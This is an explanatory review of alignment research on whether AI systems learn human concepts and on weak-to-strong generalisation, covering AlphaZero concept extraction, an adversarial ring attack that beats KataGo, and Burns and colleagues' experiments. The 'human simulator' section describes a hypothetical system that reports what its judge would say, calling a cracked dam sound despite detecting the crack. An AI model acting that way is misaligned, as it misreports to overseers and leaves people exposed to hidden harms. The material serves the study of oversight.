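Schut and colleagues required that examples of a candidate concept help an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero find the right move in new positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's own games did not explain them consistently better than patterns from human games. The first test does not show that 97.6 per cent of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable, since many candidates may have applied to only a single position. The study's findings cover only the concepts that passed both tests.

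Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. The study was tiny, and each test had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain was one extra puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier puzzles. The players' comments are more persuasive, because they called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural" yet could explain why they worked.

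Schut and colleagues also tested for a causal effect. Using concepts that people had already labelled, they pushed the network's activity in the direction of a concept and found that AlphaZero could solve more puzzles on that theme. So at least some of these directions influence its moves.

Much of what surprised the grandmasters was disagreement, as defined above. AlphaZero has a concept close to king safety but puts less weight on it than people do. In one puzzle it left its king in the centre and advanced a pawn on the side of the board, whereas a human player would probably have moved the king to safety. It also gave less weight to material and more to space. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn general rules about what matters in which position, while AlphaZero formed its own. This is encouraging for supervision, because people can discuss how much weight a concept deserves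 once they and the system both have it.

### A missing concept in Go

Go programs provide less reassuring evidence. KataGo, which learned mainly from self-play, is far stronger than any human professional. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games but loses to amateurs. The opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

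Go players need to know whether a group of stones is "alive", meaning safe from capture, and amateurs can easily apply this idea to a ring of stones. The Go program KataGo has a similar concept that matches the human one in almost all positions but fails on large rings. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports that KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects a fault in how the network counts *liberties*, the empty points next to a group. (A group with no liberties is captured.) He thinks the network learned a method that works when stones branch like a tree but fails when they form a loop. This could happen if each stone passes its count to the next, because a count that travels around a ring can return to its starting point and include the same liberties twice. The post questions whether this is the whole explanation, since KataGo handles some simpler problems of a similar kind.

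Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which either closed the ring or left it open, and found clear differences in a few parts of one layer. The network reacts to the ring but evaluates it incorrectly, which looks more like a mismatch than a failure to detect it.

Training on more examples only partly fixed the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested versions of KataGo that had trained on ring positions. These versions defended well against the original attack, but new opponents beat them with rings of a slightly different shape. The weakness remained after nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender. It also remained in a version built on a *vision transformer*, a network design that passes information around the board differently. The variations in shape hardly matter to a human player.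 Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs still fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn.

The missing concept was directly relevant to winning, which KataGo's training rewarded. KataGo presumably lacked it because large rings rarely matter when it plays against itself, so its faulty version of the concept rarely hurt its results. A system can thus be superhuman on average and still lack a simple human concept, and its ordinary performance won't show that the concept is missing.

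### From king safety to consent

Self-play strongly favors networks that represent king safety, because a player whose king is in danger tends to lose. Chess does not involve consent, so none of these studies could test whether a network represents that concept. It is an open question whether anything in a system's training would similarly favor learning it.

Some concepts, such as temperature, weight and king safety in chess, help anyone who wants to predict or control what happens next, whatever they care about. Others, such as "kosher", matter mainly because somebody cares about them. A chemist could analyse every molecule in a meal without needing that concept, because kosher law depends on matters such as how the animal was slaughtered and not on nutrition or taste. A supervisor of a powerful system needs both kinds of concept, and the natural abstraction hypothesis is much more convincing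 for those like temperature.

A network could learn only from physical simulation, observing trillions of scenes with bodies, tools and fluids, and come to predict the next moment of each almost perfectly. The bodies in these scenes have bones and blood, but they never decide anything. If a supervisor then showed the network a surgeon removing a healthy kidney from a healthy man, who recovers with a scar, the network might not be able to tell whether the surgeon harmed him, because that depends partly on whether the man agreed to the operation.

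People would want to know whether a man whose kidney was removed had agreed to it. If he gave the kidney to his sister, the surgeon helped him do something generous, but if the surgeon drugged him and stole it, she committed a terrible crime. The incision, blood loss and scar could be identical in both cases, and the network has no information that distinguishes them. Labelled examples of stabbings and appendix operations would only teach it a rule about bodily damage, and any such rule would treat both kidney operations alike.

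A more detailed simulation would not necessarily help. If it included every neuron in the man's brain, the donor's brain would differ from the victim's, but the differences would be spread over billions of cells and have almost no bearing on where the scalpel goes. Training on the operation alone would do little to make the network combine them into a single concept.

### Whether predicting people is enough

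The obvious reply is that brains control behavior. If the simulation runs for another month, the donor visits his sister and the victim goes to the police. A network that cannot tell the donor from the victim will make wrong predictions about what they do, and training will correct it. A system that trades with people, persuades them or works beside them also has to know what they want and what they will object to. It can learn this without sharing their values, just as a caterer can learn the kosher rules in detail without keeping them herself.

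I find no good answer to this reply where a system deals with people constantly and they can see what it does.

 It makes the second premise fairly plausible for such a system, even one that has never read a word of human text.

Training a system to predict people rewards it for learning a concept only to the extent that the concept affects what they do. Suppose a caterer whose guests keep kosher learns only from which plates come back untouched. She will soon discover that they refuse pork and shrimp, but not that a soup made with non-kosher beef stock breaks their rules, because they can't taste the difference and finish their bowls. She learns which food her guests will notice is not kosher.

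A system that learned about consent in this way might learn the concept "the person will not object afterwards" instead. This matches consent in most everyday cases, but it fails for a patient who never finds out what the surgeon did, for someone the system has manipulated into agreeing, and for a person with dementia who cannot complain. People most need protection in these cases, and a very capable system could create many more of them than its training contained. As with the rings in Go, the faulty concept would have almost no effect on the system's performance until such cases arose.

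A supervisor could add such cases to the labelled examples, though KataGo's repeated defeats suggest that a few variations may not be enough. A system that has learned about people from their whole lives, including their arguments about right and wrong, would be more likely to have the real concept. But it would also be better at predicting its supervisor's answers, and so more likely to become a human simulator.

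## How a weak supervisor can bring out more than it knows

Suppose a system already has the right concept of consent. Its supervisor still has to get it to apply that concept, using labels that are sometimes wrong. The third premise is that the system will learn from these labels to apply the concept rather than to repeat the mistakes in them. Nobody can test this on a superhuman system yet, so researchers use a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger model in place of the superhuman system.

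Burns and colleagues introduced this experiment at OpenAI. It has three steps:

1. They train a small model on correct labels for some task. This is the *weak supervisor*. It then labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
2. They train a larger model, the *strong student*, on the supervisor's labels alone.
3. They train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its performance is the *strong ceiling*.

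*Weak-to-strong generalisation* occurs when the student does better than its supervisor. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures how much better:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60 per cent of the test questions correctly, the ceiling is 90 per cent and the student scores 78 per cent. The student has gained 18 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 60 per cent, for a PGR of 0. A high PGR doesn't guarantee a reliable student, though. If the ceiling were 70 per cent, a student with a PGR of 0.9 would score 69 per cent and get almost a third of the questions wrong.

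### Results on three kinds of task

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues first used 22 public language tests, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a text. They turned every test into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The supervisor learned from correct labels on half of the examples and then labelled the other half for the student. Even with very weak supervisors, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than 50 per cent.

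The second task was to find the best next move in a chess puzzle. PGR could exceed 40 per cent when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For any one supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on the language tests it rose. This is a bad sign for supervising superintelligence, where the gap between supervisor and student would be very wide. Some students trained by very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles. These models had seen chess games in pretraining, so the weak labels seem to have suppressed some of their ability.

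In the third task, reward modelling, the models had to predict which of two answers a person preferred, using data used to train ChatGPT. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to how developers steer language models. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

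An extra stage of training before the student saw any weak labels raised PGR here by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. In this stage, the student learned to predict the text of the conversations and of all the candidate answers, without being told which answers people preferred. Burns and colleagues had expected such training to make the relevant concepts more prominent in the network, and so easier to pick out with weak labels. But some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the text itself may have helped the student.

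### Letting the student disagree

In ordinary training, the student loses points whenever it departs from its supervisor, even when the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂ₜ(x))

For a question x, f(x) is the probability that the student gives to "yes", and f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability. The term f̂ₜ(x) is the student's answer, rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. CE is *cross-entropy*, which is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The weight α sets how much the student's rounded answer counts.

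The formula has the same effect as training the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's prediction and the student's own answer, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂ₜ(x). Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, and the student's "yes" counted as 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident. Burns and colleagues started α at 0 and raised it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so that the student learns what the task is before its own answers get much weight.

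With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term increased the median PGR on the language tests from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. With smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and it lowered performance on some tests. The researchers also set t so that half of the answers in each batch counted as "yes", which relied on the tests having equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. A supervisor of a real system might not know what share of the system's actions are harmful.

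The method depends on how good the student's existing concept is. Ben, the caterer who thinks keeping kosher means avoiding pork, would confidently serve shrimp. If his supervisor correctly objected, a confidence term could help him ignore the objection.

### Passing through intermediate models

Because small gaps between supervisor and student worked better than large ones in chess, Burns and colleagues also tried *bootstrapping*. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on through two intermediate models to the final student. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, whose accuracy kept rising with size instead of levelling off as it had under direct supervision.

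In early trials, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tests and none in reward modelling. This is unsurprising because a wide gap between supervisor and student had not reduced PGR in those tasks. Where a wide gap does reduce PGR, a closer supervisor can help. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which uses a different training method, reports that a model with 7 billion weights improved much more under a supervisor of the same size than under one with 1.5 billion.

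### How flawed labels can teach a correct rule

Suppose the task is to recognise dogs in photographs, and the supervisor can recognise a dog's face but not its tail. It labels every photograph with a visible face correctly and guesses when it sees only a tail. Many photographs show both, so the student can learn from their correct labels that tails are also a sign of dogs. It can then recognise a dog from the tail alone, which its supervisor cannot do.

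*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a student can learn more than its supervisor knows in a simplified setting, where the supervisor can learn only easy signals and the student can also learn hard ones. In the paper's simulation, 30 per cent of examples contained only hard signals. The supervisor guessed on these and got about half of them wrong, so its accuracy was 85.1 per cent. A student trained on 20,000 of its labels became almost perfectly accurate early in training. According to the theorem, such a student at some point agrees with every correct label and disagrees with every wrong one. Correctly labelled examples are so plentiful that the student learns both kinds of signal from them before it fits the wrong labels.

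If training continues, the student begins to fit the wrong labels too, and in the simulation its accuracy fell back to about the supervisor's level. With only 75 labels it never gained much over the supervisor. On real images of handwritten digits, some of which the researchers had made faint, accuracy rose modestly from 85.9 to 88.3 per cent with 1,000 labels, but fell from 86.1 to 84.6 per cent with 500.

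The same mechanism might give a student a broader concept of harm than its supervisor has. A supervisor who notices only injuries would still label most beatings as harmful, and many beatings are also humiliating. A student that already represents humiliation could learn from these cases that humiliation counts as harm. The labels don't require that conclusion, though, because injury alone explains them all. If injury and humiliation never occurred together, the labels would give the student no evidence that humiliation is harmful.

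Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in language models. When the gap was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then dropped, sometimes during the first pass through the data. On the language tests, stopping at the best moment would have given a PGR about 15 points higher than at the end of training. But finding that moment requires correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched a separate set of weak labels gave only about a third of the improvement.

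On some of the language tests, a simple probe trained on correct labels could read the right answer from the original model's internal activity 72 per cent of the time, while training the whole model on correct labels reached 82 per cent. After the model had trained on the weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78 per cent, so training on flawed answers had made the correct ones easier to read from the network. This is good evidence for elicitation, although the final probe still needed correct labels.

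### Why the student does not simply copy

A strong student should be able to represent everything its supervisor can, including the supervisor's mistakes. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a forum post of November 2025, presents this as a puzzle about Bayesian learning, in which a learner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts its belief towards those that best predict the data. One of the student's hypotheses should be "these labels are whatever the supervisor would say". This hypothesis predicts the labels perfectly, so with enough data the student should come to believe it over the others.

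One answer is that a stronger model's larger set of hypotheses need not include the supervisor's exact behaviour. In the post's example, a weak model is undecided between two hypotheses about a coin, "always heads" and "always tails". Sampling its predictions one toss at a time produces a random mixture of heads and tails. A stronger model could have both of these hypotheses and many others, yet lack the hypothesis of a fair coin. A commenter objects that the weak model never believed in such a mixture, which arises only from sampling each toss separately. The post concedes that the example is a drastic simplification, but it is right more generally that imitating a system exactly can take much more capacity than the system has. An emulator for an old video game console, for instance, needs a computer considerably more powerful than the console.

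A better answer, at least for a very strong student, is that the student finds some hypotheses more plausible than others before it sees the data. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, suggests that the labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's crude rules than for the truth, but that the student starts out giving the truth a higher probability.

A small calculation shows how a student could become more accurate than its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor gets 10 per cent of labels wrong, and the student considers two hypotheses. The first is that the labels are correct apart from random errors in one case out of ten. The second is that they follow the supervisor's exact rule, including its systematic errors. The second hypothesis predicts every label, so each label favours it by 0.47 bits on average, where one bit doubles the odds. But suppose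 describing the systematic errors takes 1,000 extra bits. Because the student favours simpler hypotheses, it then starts with odds of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the first, and the second overtakes it only after about 2,100 labels. Until then, the student gives the right answer a probability of 90 per cent, and if it always chooses the more probable answer, it makes no mistakes.

The calculation also shows how the method could fail. Enough labels will favour imitating the supervisor, and fewer are needed when the supervisor's quirks are simpler. A student that already has a detailed model of its supervisor might need only a few extra bits to encode the quirks.

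The forum post proposes limiting how much the labels can change the student's beliefs. For example, the first label might double the odds of a hypothesis, the second might multiply them by √2, the third by the square root of √2, and so on. Together, the labels could never multiply the odds by more than 4, however many there were. This would prevent the supervisor's mistakes from eventually overwhelming everything else, but someone would have to decide how far to trust the supervisor. According to the post, the proposal offers no additional hope for superhuman performance or for unfamiliar situations.

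### What the proofs assume

Mathematical explanations of weak-to-strong generalisation differ in what stops the student from copying the supervisor's mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) attributes this to the student treating similar examples alike. In its film-review example, the supervisor was a crude rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained network's representation of each review. To copy a mistake on one review, the student would also have to misjudge similarly worded reviews that the supervisor got right.

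The supervisor mislabelled 11 per cent of the negative reviews it labelled, while the student got at most 4 per cent of them wrong in any of five runs. For positive reviews, the supervisor's error rate was 33 per cent, and the student's was slightly higher in its worst run, at 35 per cent. The student also classified reviews that the supervisor could not label, with error rates of at most 16 per cent for negative reviews and 29 per cent for positive ones.

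For a student that always gives neighbouring examples the same answer, the theorem reduces to

student's error ≤ disagreement with supervisor + α(1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the supervisor's error rate, and c measures how thoroughly the wrongly labelled examples mix with the correctly labelled ones. If α = 0.2, c = 0.8 and the two models disagree on 20 per cent of examples, the student's error is at most 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.16, which is lower than the supervisor's. If c = 0, the bound rises to 0.4, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement. A judge who misses every slow-acting harm would be close to c = 0, because the examples most similar to a slow poisoning are other slow poisonings, which the judge also gets wrong.

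Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a geometric explanation. Picture all the rules the student can learn as points on a floor. The true rule is one of these points, and the supervisor's rule is a lamp hanging above the floor. The student's training takes it to the point nearest the lamp, directly underneath. By Pythagoras's theorem, that point is closer to the truth than the lamp is. In terms of squared errors,

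student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where the *misfit* is how far the student still is from the supervisor's labels after training. If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15.

The result requires that the student can represent the true rule, and that any weighted average of two rules it can learn is also one it can learn. The second condition holds if training adjusts only the last layer of a network, but usually not if it adjusts every layer. Charikar and colleagues show that the result still holds, with small extra error terms, if the student can only approximate the true rule and sees limited data. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to classification. If the student can also represent the supervisor's rule exactly, the misfit is zero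 and the theorem does not guarantee any gain. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) objects that such analyses often assume the student can represent the true rule without explaining why a larger student is usually necessary.

A student that can copy its supervisor perfectly may still outperform it if training stops early. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study simple networks that learn some components of a rule much sooner than others. If training continues indefinitely, their student eventually reproduces the supervisor. If training stops at the best time, the student's error can fall to roughly the square of the supervisor's, but never below it. On a scale where answering zero to every question gives an error of 1, a supervisor with an error of 0.1 could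 produce a student with an error of about 0.01. The result applies to an infinitely wide student learning a single kind of pattern, and it depends on an approximation that they tested numerically but did not prove. If the true rule combines several kinds of pattern, each may need a different stopping time, and the gain can be smaller.

A shortage of labels can have a similar effect. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a supervisor and student of the same kind, and points out that a student with few labels has too little information to copy its supervisor exactly.

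In all of these accounts, the student improves because its own representations, limited training time or limited data keep it from copying the supervisor's mistakes. Developers can limit training time and data, but they have less control over the student's representations, and a superintelligent student would presumably be very good at copying. A student that learned from non-human data might be less able to represent the supervisor's mistakes, but it might also be less able to represent human concepts.

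### How the result has held up

EleutherAI's replication used a Qwen supervisor with half a billion weights and a student from Meta's Llama family with 8 billion. PGR was positive on all 21 language datasets that could show a difference. On four others, every model was nearly perfect. So the basic effect is not limited to OpenAI's models.

The evidence for the confidence term is weaker. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the improvements were too small and uneven to rule out chance. This is consistent with Burns and colleagues, who also found little benefit at about this size. EleutherAI tried other changes, such as having the student relabel its own training data or discarding labels that a probe disagreed with, but none helped consistently. The group suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. It is also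 possible that the student knows more and nobody has yet found a reliable way to bring it out.

More recent methods try to use weak labels only where they help. Burns and colleagues had tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, which helped only when the labels were very poor. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train a classifier to predict which questions the student can answer, then use the student's own answers for those and weak labels for the rest. Their method outperformed competing ones on three benchmarks. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the most useful examples from data with flawed labels to train models that judge reasoning in biology.

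Results are worse when the test examples differ from the student's training examples. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial damage such as blur. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of damage.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) finds a similar weakness in reward models. On the kind of data they were trained on, students using its best method, ANCHOR, scored on average 0.11 points higher than a strong model trained on correct labels. On new kinds of data, they scored 5.45 points lower than a strong model trained on correct labels for that new data. Some of this shortfall comes from the change in data, since even a model trained on correct labels loses accuracy on different data. But a supervisor who tested the students only on the familiar kind of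 data would not see the shortfall.

EleutherAI therefore argues that developers need a source of correct answers, more reliable than ordinary human judgement, to check whether a student has generalised as intended. In these experiments, the researchers already had the correct labels. They could also choose tasks that people know how to do, and the students' pretraining text may have included examples of people doing similar tasks.

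### Correct answers and motives

All of these experiments measure whether a model gives the right answer, not what it is motivated to do. Four of the 22 language tests came from a collection about ethics. In one of them, the model reads a request and an excuse, and says whether the excuse is valid. A student that gets every question right can tell good excuses from bad ones, but it might still make bad excuses itself.

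The reward-modelling task comes closer to behaviour, because developers normally use a reward model to train another system. But Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately their students predicted people's preferences, and did not use those students to train another system. They left open whether a reward model trained on weak labels would still give sensible scores to a system being optimised to raise them.

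## Whether weak supervision reaches knowledge that was never in human text

The language models that outperformed their weak supervisors had already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, some of it about the tasks they were tested on. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely, for example, that the pretraining text contained questions similar in some form to those in SciQ, a test of science questions. A student that answers them well after training on flawed labels may therefore just be reproducing how knowledgeable people answer. This problem, which they call *pretraining leakage*, could make weak-to-strong results too optimistic, because the student has already seen examples of people doing the task well and the labels only have to indicate which task the supervisor wants.

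A superhuman system will have no superhuman people to observe, so its most important abilities may come from *latent knowledge*, meaning knowledge that was never stated or demonstrated in its training data. For example, according to *AI for Biologists* (2026), networks trained on natural protein sequences group amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by electric charge and by how strongly they repel water, although nobody tells them these properties. They can also predict the effects of mutations without training on mutation data. The chess ideas that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero, which grandmasters then had to study, are also latent knowledge.

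Burns and colleagues suspect that latent knowledge is harder to elicit than knowledge a model has seen people use. On many of the seven language tests they tried, showing their largest models five correctly answered examples worked about as well as training them on correct labels. They conjecture that leakage contributes to this, since prompting works best for tasks the model has often seen.

### Photographs without labels

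Burns and colleagues ran one direct check on leakage, with images instead of text. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The students were two networks trained with DINO, a self-supervised method that teaches a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. The students saw no category labels, such as "teapot" or "beagle", during this training.

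AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. Burns and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each student's internal activity to predict AlexNet's labels, leaving the network itself unchanged. For the strong ceiling, they used the accuracy of the same networks with correct labels. On 10,000 other photographs, AlexNet was right 56.6 per cent of the time. The student with the older ResNet-50 design reached 60.7 per cent, against a ceiling of 63.7. The student with the ViT-B/8 design, a vision transformer, reached 64.2 per cent, against a ceiling of 74.9. The share of the gap that each recovered was

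ResNet-50: (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1 ≈ 0.58

ViT-B/8: (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 0.42

So weak labels can bring out categories that a network formed without ever seeing them named. A prompt could not have done this, because these networks don't take instructions. The stronger student was more accurate but recovered a smaller share of its gap, and it was still 10.7 points below its ceiling. Two students, with probes trained for different lengths of time, aren't enough to establish a trend.

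DINO trained on ImageNet's pictures without their labels, but people had still shaped the data. ImageNet's creators searched the internet for pictures of each category and had people check the results. A photograph of a teapot usually has the teapot in the middle, because somebody wanted a picture of a teapot. A network trained on footage from a wandering robot might divide up the world differently. Object categories are also perceptual. A picture shows whether something is a teapot or a beagle, but it may not show whether someone donated a kidney or had it stolen.

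Charikar and colleagues also tested molecules, which are further from human prose. The student was MolBERT, a network pretrained on molecular structures, and the supervisors were much smaller, similar networks. The students again became more accurate than their supervisors, by roughly the amount that the researchers' theorem about misfit predicts. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used the same set-up with 150 supervisors and three datasets of physical properties. Whether a molecule dissolves in water doesn't depend on human opinion, so these experiments test knowledge about the world more directly than the language tests do. But neither study set out to exclude leakage, and physical properties are even less like the concept of consent than teapots are.

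A student that outperforms its supervisor also hasn't proved that it did so with its own knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested this by also training the strong model on correct labels, then looking at questions that it still got wrong but the weak supervisor got right. If a student trained on weak labels answered these correctly, it must have learned the answers from its supervisor. On the training data, such transfer mattered at least as much as eliciting what the student already knew. Transfer might help a self-taught system, which could know more than its judge about tissue and less about consent. But the system would depend on the judge being right about whatever it had to teach.

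### The human simulator

Eliciting latent knowledge can also fail if the student becomes a *human simulator* and reports what its judge would say. Burns and colleagues take this idea from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues.

Suppose an engineer trains a system to answer the question "Is the dam sound?" The engineer relies on a single gauge, while the system also receives readings from 200 vibration sensors and can detect a crack long before the gauge moves. The system could learn to report the state of the dam, or to report what a person looking at the gauge would say. Both give the same answers as long as the gauge works. If the gauge sticks and the dam cracks, a system that reports the state of the dam will warn of the crack, while one that reports what a person would say will call the dam sound despite having detected it. More labels from the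 same engineer wouldn't help, because they would be based on the same gauge.

The students in the main experiments agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time and its student agrees with it 80 per cent of the time, they must make the same mistake on at least 10 per cent of questions. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to copy them. That is encouraging, but these students had learned to predict human writing, not the output of small neural networks like their supervisors, so a human supervisor's mistakes might be much easier for them to predict.

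Burns and colleagues therefore tested what happens when imitation is easy. In one experiment, they recorded a language model's internal activity on the SciQ questions and gave the supervisor only some of the recorded features. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor's rule exactly, and it did little better than the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with an equal number of random ones, which the student could not predict, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. When they instead added random errors to the supervisor's own, the student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, and its accuracy came close to that of the original supervisor.

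The most extreme test added a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to every question, with the supervisor's answer filled in, so the student only had to copy a word. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 in ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. The last figure has an uncertainty of ±0.108, so the average could easily be zero, although the confidence term still helped on several tests. The test is extreme because human judges won't print their answers next to the question. But the student had the same knowledge as before and the labels were equally accurate, so knowing the answer is not enough to make the student give it.

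### Two protections that may not come together

A self-taught system might be worse at imitating people than one trained on human examples. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes a comparison from the AlphaGo Zero project between a network trained on professional Go games and one trained by self-play. The self-taught network became stronger after about 20 hours and ended up about 500 rating points ahead, equivalent to winning about 95 per cent of games. Throughout training, however, it was worse at predicting the professionals' moves.

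Ignorance of people protects a system only from copying mistakes that it would need some knowledge of people to predict. When Burns and colleagues made labels wrong on the longest questions, student models learned those errors much faster than a weak model's natural errors. The students could learn this pattern without any insight into the supervisor. If a judge always misses harms that take years to appear, a system could likewise learn to ignore them without knowing anything about the judge.

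A self-taught system may also lack the concept its supervisor is labelling, which leaves four possible cases.

| | Predicts its judge easily | Predicts its judge poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the concept** | The concept and the judge's habits both fit the labels. The system may become a human simulator. | Many of the judge's mistakes look like noise, and the system can do better than its judge. |
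| **Lacks the concept** | The system learns to give the judge's answers, including the wrong ones. | The system uses whatever feature fits the labels best, such as bodily damage in place of harm. |

The most encouraging results come from students that had the concept and could not easily predict their supervisor. For example, a simple probe of the DINO networks' features could not easily reproduce the particular mistakes of their supervisor, AlexNet. When the supervisor's answer was included in each question given to the language models, they could trivially predict their supervisor, and nearly all the improvement disappeared. None of these experiments deliberately used a student that lacked the concept, and a system trained only on simulated bodies could well lack it.

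### What pretraining has to supply

Two theory papers from May 2026 analyze how much prior knowledge a student model needs before weak labels can help. Both represent a concept as a direction in a high-dimensional space.

In Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, each example x is a list of d random numbers that vary more in one direction, v, than in any other. The correct answer depends on how far x lies along a possibly different direction, v\*:

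x ~ N(0, I + λvvᵀ), y = f(v\* · x), ρ = |v · v\*|

In this model, v is the most prominent direction in the data, and λ sets how much it stands out. The alignment ρ is 1 if v is also the direction that matters for the answer, and 0 if the two are at right angles. Pretraining estimates v by finding the direction in which unlabelled examples vary most.

A student without pretraining starts in a random direction, whose correlation with v\* is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. For certain hard functions f, Yao and colleagues prove that such a student makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d. A pretrained student can do better than its supervisor if v is prominent enough to detect and close enough to v\*, the supervisor's bias is small, and the training steps are not too large. It then moves towards v\* until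 the supervisor's bias stops it.

For three example functions, the proof guarantees success only if the student starts close to the truth, with a limit between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees depending on the function. In simulations, the student could start up to about 50 degrees away and still succeed. So the labels can correct a student that starts in roughly the right direction, but not one whose starting direction is unrelated to the truth.

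Yao and colleagues also tested real language models, using 154 saved copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different stages of pretraining. The supervisors had about a billion weights, and the tasks were to judge which answers were more helpful or harmless. Students built from roughly the first 15 copies of Pythia failed to beat their supervisor. Students built from later copies succeeded, and the improvement eventually levelled off. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, the accuracy of a linear probe trained on correct labels accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in weak-to-strong performance. Some of this relationship is expected, because the student was itself a linear readout of the same frozen network. Pretraining on human text also provided both concepts and leakage, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

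The mathematics requires only that something prominent in the pretraining data align with the concept, so the data need not come from people. Self-play can meet this requirement for king safety. In simulated operations, however, almost all the variation is in tissue, blood and instruments, so ρ for consent could be close to 0. Real networks learn many directions instead of one, so consent need not be the most prominent, but the network would still have to represent it somehow.

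*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes less about what the student already knows. The student only needs to know a smaller space of s dimensions that contains the right direction, not the direction itself. For example, it might know that the answer depends on some combination of 128 features out of 1,024, but not which combination. The student generates examples that lie almost entirely in this smaller space, and the supervisor scores them. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of examples the student needs grows roughly as s^1.5 and hardly depends on d, the full number of dimensions.

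In a simulation with these sizes, the parts of the student that started with some alignment reached a correlation of about 0.95 with the right direction within 10,000 steps, while ordinary training on correct labels had not finished after 20 million. The labels only partly explain the difference, since ordinary training also used examples spread over all 1,024 dimensions and did not transform the labels in the same way.

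Awano and Suzuki's guarantee is also limited. It requires a supervisor that is already very accurate, and they do not prove that the student becomes more accurate than the supervisor on the task being taught. The student surpasses the supervisor by retaining abilities on other tasks, which the supervisor never had. A human judge of a superintelligent system would want a stronger guarantee, because the system would have to correct the judge's mistakes about harm itself.

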